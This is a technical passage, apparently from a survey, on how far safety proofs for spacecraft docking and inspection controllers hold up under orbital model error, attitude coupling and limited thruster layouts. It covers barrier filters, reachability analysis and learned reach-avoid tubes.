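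The speed-limit proof has ample braking margin to accommodate an eccentric orbit. Under the CW equations, keeping the limit at 150 m takes at most 0.0015 m/s² of the 0.083 m/s² of braking available. An eccentricity of 0.1 would lower the perigee of an orbit this size to an altitude of about 130 km. The tidal bound would then grow from 3n²r to about 4.5n²r, and the required braking would rise to 0.0018 m/s². The Coriolis terms would also change, but they still could not alter the deputy's speed.

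Weaker thrusters leave less room for model error. With 10 mN of thrust, the planar limit can be satisfied out to 100 m under the CW equations, but if 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² of acceleration is reserved for model error, the proof holds only out to 88 m.

Coasting for a few minutes is an intermediate case. The 500-second collision check by Dunlap and colleagues uses the exact CW solution. A constant acceleration error of 4 × 10⁻⁵ m/s², large enough to cover an eccentricity of 0.01 within 150 m of the chief, would shift the deputy about 5 m from its predicted position over those 500 seconds. Enlarging a 10 m keep-out sphere to about 15 m would restore the guarantee.

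No such fixed margin can make a guarantee hold for unlimited time. The deputy that starts 100 m above the chief follows an ellipse that extends 200 m ahead of the chief. The ellipse drifts 57 m per orbit, so its front end reaches the chief after about three and a half orbits, or six hours. The deputy may then hit the chief or pass some metres away, depending on timing. A larger keep-out sphere would only change when the problem arises.

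The terminal set is therefore the weak point of a backup monitor, even though the burn that leads to it has ample thrust. The monitor needs either a better orbital model or working thrusters to correct the drift. An ellipse that is safe for all time under the CW equations might be safe for one orbit in reality, which could be enough if operators can restart the engines within 102 minutes.

### A margin of one ten-millionth

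A proof may not be robust even when the flight is short and the thrusters are strong, because the proven margin may be tiny. For example, the reach-while-avoid certificate V of Mandal, Amir and colleagues has a verified decrease of only 10⁻⁷ per step.

Within the chain's starting region, an eccentricity of 0.01 shifts the deputy's velocity from the CW prediction by about 10⁻⁵ m/s each second. For the verified decrease of 10⁻⁷ to survive that error, V would have to change by less than 0.01 for each 1 m/s of velocity. Such a small dependence on velocity is implausible for a function that has to keep the deputy under a speed limit. If V changes by up to 5 for each 1 m/s, the error can raise it by 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times the verified decrease.

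The controller would very probably still dock, but the original proof would no longer guarantee it. Second-order gravity alone would not invalidate the proof, since it changes the velocity by only 10⁻¹⁰ m/s per step in this region. If Marabou could verify the training target of 10⁻⁴ per step, the certificate would also remain valid under eccentricity inside the region where V is smooth.

V is not smooth at the speed limit, because its value is set by hand to 1.2 at every unsafe state. A verified next state could lie just below the limit, where a tiny error could push it over. A better repair is to add two variables to the verifier's one-step query, one for the unknown acceleration along each axis. Both enter the update linearly, so the query keeps its form, and Marabou would search for the worst disturbance along with the worst state. The new query might take longer, and some certificates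 might fail and need retraining.

In the typical linear design of Jain and colleagues, V falls to 0.772 of its previous value at each step, which leaves more room for error. Errors from eccentricity are proportional to the deputy's position and velocity, so they shrink along with V as the deputy approaches. Drag and thruster errors don't shrink, so they would leave a small permanent offset. The exact-arithmetic checker would still have to confirm the decrease for the whole range of coefficients.

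### Barriers with thrust held in reserve

Robust barriers account for model error in the safety condition. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2021) consider a disturbance with a known bound. The filter must choose a thrust that satisfies the barrier condition for the worst disturbance within that bound.

For the speed limit, this subtracts the disturbance bound from the permitted acceleration. A filter that allows for a disturbance of 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² brakes that much harder when the deputy is at the limit, which takes an extra 0.6 mN of thrust. In continuous time with γ = 0.1 per second, if the filter ignores the disturbance, the speed settles at no more than 0.0005 m/s above the limit.

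Breeden and Panagou also cover rules about position, with h at most zero in safe states. For a keep-out sphere, h is the sphere's radius minus the distance to the chief, and its rate of change is the closing speed. Their first robust barrier is

H = h + |w|w/(2a_max)

where w is the highest closing speed consistent with the disturbance, and a_max is the deceleration that the thrusters can still deliver against the worst disturbance. When the deputy is closing, H ≤ 0 is the stopping-distance condition from before, with the reserve written into it.

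Distinguishing w from the measured closing speed accounts for disturbances that act directly on position. A force error acts only through the acceleration, in the same directions as thrust, so reducing a_max is enough to account for eccentricity, the bulge and drag. With the standard thrusters, a_max falls from 0.078 to 0.07795 m/s².

The theorem requires a_max to be positive everywhere in the safe set. If a spacecraft operates over a wide range of distances, a single worst-case value may be far too cautious, or no positive value may exist. Breeden and Panagou's second barrier replaces the constant with a known function of h, such as the pull of gravity at each height. The test then resembles an energy balance in which the deputy's kinetic energy must not exceed the energy that the available deceleration can remove before the deputy reaches the boundary. This avoids some unnecessary braking,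 but engineers must find a suitable function.

Their third construction simulates a fixed evasive maneuver and uses the worst future value of h along the path, much as a backup monitor does. They tested the methods in simulations of an asteroid flyby with weak thrusters and of operations close to an asteroid with strong ones. These are not CW problems, but in CW problems too the thrusters must have some thrust left after countering the disturbance, so no robust barrier can protect a deputy whose engines have failed.

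### Widening the backup path

A backup monitor checks a simulated path, and the real deputy will stray from it. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the path with a tube. If the disturbance is at most ξ, the tube's radius after time τ is

δ(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

where L limits how quickly two nearby paths can separate. Every state in the tube must be safe, and the whole end of the tube must lie in the terminal set. The filter also subtracts the worst immediate effect of the disturbance when it chooses the current thrust. Most of the required quantities already exist in an ordinary backup filter, so the extra computation is negligible.

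The general formula is very loose for orbital motion. In metres and seconds, L is about 1 for a deputy that coasts or fires at a constant thrust, because a velocity difference of 1 m/s separates two paths by 1 m every second. The table uses ξ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s².

| Length of backup path | Radius from the general formula | Displacement under a constant error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1.1 m | 0.0025 m |
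| 20 s | 24 km | 0.01 m |

van Wijk and colleagues see the same trade-off in a double-integrator example with a much larger disturbance, 8% of the maximum control acceleration. Lengthening the backup path first enlarges the set of states that they can certify and then shrinks it, as the tube outgrows the terminal set.

They point out that the tube can be made tighter by exploiting linearity when the system is linear, or by choosing a backup controller that draws neighbouring paths together, so that the tube's radius levels off. Their second example uses such a controller on a rotating spacecraft that must keep its spin below 1 radian per second. Under a changing disturbance, the standard filter broke this limit several times, while the robust filter kept it.

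Even the linear bound is too loose for a long coast. On the 100 m ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.01, the model error stays below 2 × 10⁻⁵ m/s². A tube that allows for any disturbance of that size must include a constant push along the track, which would move the deputy 1.1 km in one orbit. The actual drift is 57 m, because the error follows a known pattern and mostly cancels. A better orbital model uses that pattern, which is lost when only the size of the error is bounded.

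The method also assumes that the backup controller keeps the deputy inside the terminal set under every permitted disturbance. Coasting on an ellipse with the engines off does not satisfy this assumption, but using feedback to hold the deputy in a small region around a resting point ahead of the chief can, if the thrusters are strong enough. With this backup, the robust version protects against a bad policy but not against engine failure.

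van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another gap. Their optimisation does not always have a solution, because the set it tries to preserve may not be control-invariant. When it fails, the monitor can follow the backup controller, which keeps the deputy in a larger safe set until a solution exists again.

*Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reduces this conservatism by estimating the disturbance during flight. The margin then has to cover the estimation error and its effect on the predicted path. This seems well suited to eccentricity, whose effects change over thousands of seconds while the filter runs every second. But it requires a proven bound on the estimation error, and sensor noise can make a slowly changing acceleration of 10⁻⁵ m/s² hard to detect.

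### Reachable sets on a changing orbit

Computing the set of states that bounded thrust could reach on an elliptical orbit is straightforward without a neural network in the loop. *Convex Pursuit-Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (2026) uses *support functions*, which give the farthest extent of a set in a chosen direction. For a linear system, this is the extent of the set reached by coasting plus the most that thrust could add at each moment in that direction. When each axis has its own thrust limit, full thrust one way or the other along each axis always achieves this maximum.

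This calculation doesn't require constant coefficients, so it works with the Yamanaka-Ankersen matrices as well as the CW ones, though each point in the orbit needs its own matrix. The result is exact for the linear model, so it can prove that a pursuing spacecraft cannot reach its target. The ellipsoids and samples that other studies use can only estimate this.

Engineers can verify a neural policy on an eccentric orbit in two ways. They can use the time-varying matrices and repeat the proof for short arcs of the orbit, or they can keep the CW matrices and add an unknown acceleration of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² at every step, which covers all orbital positions at once. For an eccentricity of 0.01 and a docking of a few minutes, the second looks simpler. But this bound would be 5,000 times the allowance needed for second-order gravity, and over 850 seconds it could widen the computed position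 range by up to 18 m in each direction if the analysis ignored the policy's corrections.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle both nonlinear gravity and a worst-case disturbance. It divides the state space into a grid and works backwards in time, assuming the best thrust and the worst disturbance at each point. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* applies this method to planar rendezvous. As printed, the paper's equations add the same disturbance to both axes, so they leave out disturbances with opposite signs on the two axes.

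The computation is demanding mainly because the grid is large. With 50 values per variable, the planar problem has 6.25 million grid points and the three-dimensional problem has over 15 billion. An elliptical orbit adds no variable to a calculation that already steps through time, but the result then holds only for one starting position of the chief.

Some studies use random noise to represent physics that the CW equations omit. *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (2018) places both spacecraft in the same elliptical orbit but models their motion with the CW equations plus noise. This gives a probability of success, not a guarantee, and random noise is a poor substitute for eccentricity. The effect on velocity of noise that is independent from step to step grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a steady error grows in proportion to the number of steps.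 These effects differ by a factor of only about two over the five steps in that study, but would differ by a factor of about 21 over 450 steps.

Guaranteeing that a spacecraft stays safe while coasting requires backward reachable sets computed from an accurate model. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) plans an approach to the Gateway, a planned station on an elongated orbit near the Moon where the CW equations do not apply. It computes the sets of states that would drift into a forbidden region at each later time and keeps the planned path outside all of them. It makes the problem tractable by repeatedly approximating the nonlinear motion as linear around the current plan, but a strict guarantee would also need a bound on the approximation error.

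A deputy with partly working thrusters has more options. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) also considers a spacecraft near the Gateway. It computes sets of states from which the spacecraft can still steer clear after a failure, allowing for limited thrust, imperfect measurements and perturbed motion. Both lunar methods cover only a fixed period.

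### How much the whole loop amplifies an error

Another approach is to bound how far disturbances can push the closed loop from its undisturbed path. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for a docking controller, using the standard spacecraft mass and mean motion. The controller adds a neural network's output to linear feedback. Like the competition's network, this one has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, but it was trained by supervised learning to supply a small correction.

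Suppose two flights start in the same state and experience different disturbances. The *gain* G guarantees that, up to any step,

sum of |difference in state|² ≤ G² × sum of |difference in disturbance|²

Disturbances are in newtons, and the state combines metres with metres per second. The proof describes each uncertain part of the loop by an inequality between its inputs and outputs, called an *integral quadratic constraint*. For example, if a thruster's force may be wrong by up to 5%, the sum of its squared errors is at most 0.05² times the sum of its squared commands. Each tanh unit satisfies a similar inequality because its slope is between 0 and 1. A solver looks for one quadratic function of the state that combines all the inequalities into the bound above.

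| Method | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| All neurons in one large problem | 1.15 |
| Reduced problem, best version | 1.23 |
| Network replaced by a single sensitivity limit | 1.79 to 2.10 |

The reduced problem is the paper's main contribution, since the full one becomes too large for deep networks. For docking, it costs little accuracy.

With a gain of 1.15, orbital model errors are negligible near the chief. An acceleration error of 10⁻⁵ m/s² corresponds to a force of 0.12 mN on a 12 kg deputy. If the error lasts for 60 steps, it changes the final position and velocity by a combined total of at most about 0.001, or roughly a millimetre.

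The bound implicitly requires a minimum thrust. If a steady push holds the deputy at rest away from its usual resting point, the inequality can hold over many steps only if the controller pushes back with at least 1/1.15 = 0.87 N per metre of displacement. Two standard thrusters firing together can supply 1.41 N, so beyond about 1.6 m the controller commands more than they can deliver. The docking model includes the 5% thruster error but no thrust limit, so for the standard deputy the result can apply only to the last metre or two.

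Wang and colleagues also use Euler steps. Their disturbance enters the same way as thrust, so it does not account for the 4 cm of movement that Euler steps leave out of a full-thrust burn. A gain bound cannot establish that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit unless the undisturbed flight stays below that limit by a known margin.

Integral quadratic constraints can also describe orbital perturbations. *Integral Quadratic Constraints and Safety Certificates for Uncertainty Characterization* (Garcia Burgos, 2023) treats drag, sensor noise, thruster errors and the effects of Earth's bulge that a linear model omits as uncertainties around a linear controller, and compares the resulting worst-case bounds with 1,000 random simulations. The analysis by Wang and colleagues could use the same description for a neural controller, though each added uncertainty would tend to loosen the bound.

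### Feedback that needs no orbital model

*Funnel control*, which dates from the early 2000s, dispenses with the equations of motion. The deputy follows a reference path, and the controller keeps its measured error, E, below a chosen width, W, which can shrink over time. For constant W, one common form first computes

E₁ = E/W and E₂ = (dE/dt)/W + E₁/(1 − |E₁|²)

and then commands a thrust of −E₂/(1 − |E₂|²). The denominators approach zero near the edge of the funnel, so the correction grows without limit as the error approaches it. The proof needs the deputy to start inside the funnel and thrust to act on its acceleration in a known sense, but it needs no values for e, J₂ or the air density.

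A funnel controller can also supervise a policy during training, applying its correction only near the funnel's edge. The guarantee covers the deviation from the reference path, so the designer must choose a path and funnel width that keep the deputy clear of obstacles and below the speed limit.

The proof relies on measurements rather than a model. If the position sensor is wrong by 10 cm, the deputy can be 10 cm outside the funnel while the controller detects no violation. The proof also assumes continuous feedback, so a one-second hold needs a separate argument.

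The thrust limit is a more serious obstacle. With the formula in newtons, the command reaches 1 N when |E₂| is 0.62, and beyond that the standard thrusters cannot deliver it along a single axis. Engineers can avoid this by widening the funnel or slowing the reference path. But to prove that 1 N will always be enough, they need an orbital model to bound the forces that the controller has to overcome.

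## Attitude coupling and thrusters that cannot push in every direction

Every proof so far assumes that the deputy can thrust along the axes of Hill's frame regardless of its orientation. Real thrusters are fixed to the spacecraft's body, so the direction of thrust turns with the spacecraft, which makes the equations nonlinear. If the thrusters can't push in every direction, the speed-limit proof also fails, although an eccentric orbit barely affects it.

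### From four states to thirteen

A coupled model has to track the deputy's orientation, or *attitude*. In the plane, this adds an angle and its rate, so the model has six states instead of four. In three dimensions, engineers usually describe attitude with a *quaternion* q, four numbers whose squares add up to one. Together with three rotation rates ω, three position coordinates and three velocity components, the model has 13 states.

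Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, use such a model with the standard mass, thrust and mean motion:

dv/dt = CW terms + R(q)F/m

dq/dt = ½Ξ(q)ω

J·dω/dt = τ − ω × Jω

F is the thrust in body axes, and the rotation matrix R(q) converts it to Hill's frame. Ξ(q) is a matrix built from the entries of q. The third line is Euler's equation for a rigid body, where J is the inertia and τ is the torque from three reaction wheels. Translation still follows the CW equations.

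The product R(q)F makes the translational dynamics nonlinear because the thrust is now multiplied by a function of the state instead of a constant. In the plane, for example, a thruster at angle θ to the x axis contributes (F/m)·cos θ to the acceleration along x and (F/m)·sin θ along y.

Barrier filters cope well with this. The filter knows the current attitude, and the equations are still linear in thrust and torque, so it still solves a quadratic program. Other methods lose more:

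- The one-second update is no longer a fixed affine map, because the deputy turns during the step. At 2° per second, a held thrust of 1 N adds 0.0015 m/s at right angles to its original direction. That exceeds the 0.001 m/s margin that covered the time between checks.
- Marabou's one-step query no longer reduces to linear cases, because it would contain the network's output multiplied by sines and cosines.
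- Halving every side of a box of states gives 8,192 smaller boxes in 13 dimensions, compared with 16 in four.

The printed model also omits the rotation of Hill's frame. Euler's equation gives rotation rates relative to a non-rotating frame, but Dunlap and colleagues use these rates unchanged to update an attitude measured relative to Hill's frame. The difference is only 0.06° per second, which feedback can easily correct, but it adds up to almost 180° over a typical 3,000-second inspection.

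### A turn that takes longer than the approach

The speed-limit proof assumed that the deputy can decelerate at 0.083 m/s² in any direction. Suppose instead that the deputy has a single main thruster and turns at 1° per second. It is 10 m from the chief and closing at 0.22 m/s, the speed limit at that distance, with its thrust pointing sideways.

Obeying the limit takes only 0.00045 m/s² of braking, about half a percent of full thrust, but the deputy can't brake in this attitude. It needs 90 seconds to turn by 90°, and it covers about 20 m in that time. It reaches the chief halfway through the turn, 10% over the limit. Once the thruster points the right way, the deputy can stop within 0.3 m.

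The deputy could fire before it finishes turning, but after 10° of rotation, 1 N of thrust provides only 0.17 N of braking and 0.98 N of sideways push. The sideways push might make the deputy miss the chief, but it would also add speed. A deputy that has just accelerated towards the chief must turn more than 90° before its thrust provides any braking.

Dunlap and colleagues limit rotation to 2° per second, and their reaction wheels take two seconds to reach that rate and two more to stop. Even at this faster rate, a 90° turn takes 47 seconds, during which the deputy covers 10.4 m and still reaches the chief.

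One solution is to make the permitted speed depend on attitude. If turning the thruster to the braking direction takes a time T, a deputy with speed v and deceleration a can stop within a distance d only if

vT + v²/2a ≤ d

For d = 10 m, this gives the following maximum speeds, ignoring the time needed to start and stop the turn.

| Turn needed before braking | At 1° per second | At 2° per second |
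|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.29 m/s | 1.29 m/s |
| 90° | 0.110 m/s | 0.216 m/s |
| 180° | 0.055 m/s | 0.110 m/s |

The filter must then restrict rotation as well as thrust, because turning away from the braking direction lowers the permitted speed.

The speed limit alone is easier to satisfy. It never falls below 0.2 m/s, so a deputy coasting near the chief at a few millimetres per second below that speed can finish its turn without exceeding the limit. But the deputy could still hit the chief while staying within the limit.

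The other solution is to use thrusters that cover every direction. Dunlap and colleagues assume six, one each way along each body axis. The forces they can produce fill a cube that contains a sphere of radius 1 N, and turning the deputy doesn't change that sphere. At least 1 N is therefore available in every direction at every attitude, so the continuous-time proof of the speed limit holds unchanged.

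Six thrusters are enough there because reaction wheels supply the torque. If thrusters that push only one way must provide both force and torque, full control takes at least seven. *Optimal Thruster Configuration for 6-DOF Control of a Small Satellite* (2026) lists layouts with seven or more thrusters, and *Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous and Soft Docking* (2018) recommends always designing the layout for full control of position and attitude.

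With only six thrusters, one failure removes a direction of thrust, and the turning problem returns whenever the deputy needs to thrust in that direction to brake. *Optimization of Fault-Tolerant Thruster Configurations for Satellite Control* (2026) looks for thruster layouts that tolerate failures and describes controllers for spacecraft with too few thrust directions as somewhat impractical.

Some controllers do work with a single thrust direction. The one in *Time Shift Governor for Constrained Control of Spacecraft Orbit and Attitude* (2024) switches the thruster off when it points too far from the commanded direction. This prevents thrust in the wrong direction, but the deputy coasts while it turns, so the stopping condition above still applies.

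### A docking port that moves when the spacecraft turns

Attitude also matters because a docking port is usually some distance from the centre of mass. If c is the port's position in body axes, measured from the centre of mass, then

port position = r + R(q)c

port velocity = v + ω × R(q)c

*Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar, 2020) uses these equations to simulate an Apollo docking. The docking port is 4.479 m from the centre of mass, so a 5° tilt, the largest attitude error allowed about each axis, moves the port 0.39 m sideways. This is more than twice the permitted position error of 0.15 m, so the centre of mass has to move to compensate.

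If the standard speed limit applied to such a port, turning at 1° per second could add 0.078 m/s to the port's speed, or 39% of the limit at the chief. A filter that checks only the centre of mass would not account for this added speed. The port's acceleration also includes (dω/dt) × R(q)c, so the barrier condition contains both torque and thrust, and the filter has to choose them together.

This effect hardly matters for a small deputy. The 12 kg deputy has the same inertia as a uniform cube 17 cm wide. A port on one face of that cube would be about 9 cm from the centre and would move at 3 mm/s when the cube turns at 2° per second.

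In the satellite-servicing study by Parikh and colleagues, the same coupling affects the measurements. Each small module finds its position with an off-centre range sensor, so an error in its estimated attitude also causes a position error. The barriers enclose each cube-shaped module in a sphere large enough for every orientation, so they don't depend on attitude. This is safe but conservative, since the sphere extends 73% farther from the centre than the cube's faces do. The sphere also can't represent the final contact, when two faces have to meet.

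The planar barriers in that study use a double integrator instead of the CW equations.

### One filter or several

The inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues enforces nine kinds of rule in one quadratic program. Some of the attitude rules build on an attitude-only filter in McQuinn (2024), *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*. The table shows the average percentage of time steps in which policies broke each rule when trained and tested with and without the filter.

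| Rule | Depends on | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 15 m from the chief | Thrust | 0.144 | 0 |
| Speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus 7.5n times the distance | Thrust | 4.242 | 0.001 |
| Stay within 800 m | Thrust | 0.003 | 0 |
| No collision during a 500 s coast | Thrust | 0.989 | 0 |
| At most 5 m/s along each axis | Thrust | 0 | 0.061 to 0.079 |
| Keep the sensor away from the Sun | Torque | 0.496 | 0 |
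| Stay below the maximum temperature | Torque | 0 | 0.007 |
| Keep enough battery charge | Torque | 0 | 0 |
| Turn at no more than 2° per second | Torque | 0 | 0 |
| Any rule | Both | 4.736 | 0.215 |

The program handles translation and rotation together, but no rule involves both. Heating and charging depend on which way the deputy faces, and the other torque rules concern only pointing and rotation. Because thrusters and wheels are also separate actuators, two smaller programs, one for thrust and one for torque, would give the same commands. The study is good evidence that barriers work on a 13-state model, but it doesn't test a rule that couples position and attitude.

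The speed limit can still be proved on its own. Its slope is 7.5n instead of 2n, so the limit falls faster as the deputy approaches, and obeying it at 800 m can require up to 0.052 m/s² of braking. The six thrusters provide more than this, 0.083 m/s² in every direction.

There is no proof that the deputy can obey all nine rules at once. The program can relax any rule except safe separation, with a large penalty for doing so, and Dunlap and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to conflicts between rules. They say that a rule that must never be broken should have a slack weight of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that breaking the rule carries no penalty, so the software presumably gives such rules no slack at all.

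The policy chose a new command every ten seconds, while the filter ran every second. The final policies used more propellant with the filter (15.9 m/s of velocity change) than without it (10.9 m/s).

*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that couples position and attitude. The spacecraft uses a seven-jointed arm to catch a tumbling target and must keep a sensor pointed at the grasping point. The direction to that point changes as the spacecraft moves, so its thrust affects the torque it needs.

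Meinert and colleagues use three filters in sequence rather than a single large one, because different teams often build the subsystems and because smaller programs suit slow space processors. The first filter computes a safe thrust under the CW equations. The second takes that thrust as known and computes a safe torque, and the third does the same for the arm. None of the filters needs a worst-case margin for the others, because each receives the commands already computed.

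The drawback is that a later filter can't change an earlier decision. A spacecraft 2 m from the grasping point and moving sideways at 0.1 m/s has to turn at 2.9° per second to keep pointing at it. If the spacecraft can turn at only 2° per second, the attitude filter has no solution, although a combined filter could have slowed the sideways motion in time. To guarantee safety, the thrust filter would need an extra rule that keeps the required turn rate within the spacecraft's limit.

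The thrust filter also applies its force limits in Hill's frame before converting the command to body axes. If each axis has its own limit, a permitted diagonal command can require one pair of thrusters to deliver up to 1.73 times its available thrust. Oestreich and colleagues set their limits in the target's frame, which causes the same problem. Limiting the total force to what a single pair can deliver would make every command feasible at every attitude.

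### A learned reach-avoid tube for docking

*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) deals with the full 13-state docking problem. A *backward reach-avoid tube* contains every state from which the deputy can reach the docking position within a given time without colliding. A value function V describes the tube and is at most zero inside it.

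Computing V exactly on a grid is infeasible, since 51 points per state variable would mean about 10²² grid points. The researchers instead trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units to approximate V for a ten-second horizon. The loss penalized violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which the true V satisfies, and differences between the network's output and the cost of trajectories found by a planner. Training started with short horizons and moved to longer ones only after the network passed a check against the planner.

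In flight, the controller calculates how V changes with velocity, converts that direction into body axes, and fires each thruster pair at full power in the direction that lowers V fastest. Outside the tube, it still fires to lower V, and a second network overrides it when a collision threatens.

| Model | Docked | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar, 6 states | 99.94% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
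| Full, 13 states | 98.88% | 0.58% | 0.54% |

Each row covers 10,000 simulated flights from random starts. When all three methods were run from the same 500 starts with the full model, the controller docked 99.2% of the time and took 16 milliseconds per step. A planner that used the same network docked 83% of the time but took more than 12 seconds per step, and a standard planner never docked.

The 58 collisions in the 13-state test suggest a true collision rate of roughly 0.45% to 0.75% for starting states sampled the same way. They also show that the learned controller doesn't guarantee safety for every starting state in the range.

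The planar model allows a partial check of the tube itself. Thrust there acts along fixed axes, so translation and rotation are independent, and the researchers could compute a reference tube by solving a four-state problem and a two-state problem on grids. The network included 81% of the states in the reference tube and 0.15% of the states outside it. Some of these apparent false inclusions may come from errors in the grid solution, but a formal guarantee can't allow any. The 13-state tube has no grid solution to compare against.

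The simulations also leave out disturbances and tumbling targets, and they allow 20 N of thrust in both directions along every body axis. An exact tube for a deputy with a single thruster would automatically account for the time the deputy needs to turn, but a ten-second horizon is too short to cover a 90-second turn.

| Work | Translation model | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and colleagues, inspection | CW | Conditional theorem for the barriers, plus 1,000 test flights |
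| Meinert and colleagues, tumbling target | CW in the filter | Conditional theorem for the barriers, plus simulations |
| Parikh and colleagues, servicing | Double integrator in the planar barriers | Theorem for exact states, 500 runs with estimated ones |
| Oestreich and colleagues, Apollo docking | Double integrator | Statistical, 1,000 dockings in 1,000 runs |
| Thorup and colleagues, docking | CW | Statistical, 10,000 runs |

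The conditional theorems hold only if the filter's optimization problem always has a solution without slack and the filter acts continuously. No result in the table proves that a learned 13-state controller docks safely.

### When translation can be treated alone

Many engineers use a separate controller for attitude and prove safety only for translation. Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do this with a barrier filter based on the CW equations. *Long-Range Rendezvous and Docking Maneuver Control of Satellite* (2025) argues against treating attitude and translation separately because this ignores their coupling, but acknowledges that coupled models take much more computation.

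The usual argument for ignoring attitude is that attitude control is fast enough to have the thruster pointing the right way when the deputy needs it. For stopping, this holds only if the longest possible turning time T satisfies the earlier condition, vT + v²/2a ≤ d, where d is the distance left. The condition allows 44 seconds of turning at 10 m and 0.22 m/s, but less than four seconds at 1 m and the speed limit.

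The wheels in the inspection study can accelerate the deputy's rotation at 1°/s², so a 180° turn takes 27 seconds even with no limit on rotation rate. A deputy with one thruster may have to make that turn before it can brake, so at 1 m it would have to be moving slower than 0.04 m/s to be sure of stopping. Rotation therefore can't be treated as much faster than translation at close range, where stopping in time matters most.

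Proofs about the policy itself put a stricter limit on T. The reachable sets and certificates described earlier assume that thrust points in its new direction from the start of each one-second step, so T must be far shorter than a second unless the proof models the delay.

The defence also assumes that the attitude controller is free to aim the thruster. In the imitation-learning study, that controller keeps the navigation sensors pointed at the target throughout the approach. A spacecraft that must keep its sensors on the target can't also turn its engine wherever translation requires, however fast it rotates, so it needs thrusters that can push in every direction.

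With such thrusters, the deputy doesn't have to turn before it brakes, and the remaining coupling is an error in the direction of thrust. A pointing error of 1° diverts 1.7% of the force sideways. In a 1 N burn, this causes a sideways acceleration of 0.0015 m/s², about 30 times the allowance for orbital model error on an eccentric orbit. The sideways force is still small compared with the available thrust, so a robust barrier like those of Breeden and Panagou can treat it as a bounded disturbance, provided the attitude controller has a proven error bound. This doesn't work for a single thruster that points the wrong way, because the disturbance would then be as large as the thrust.
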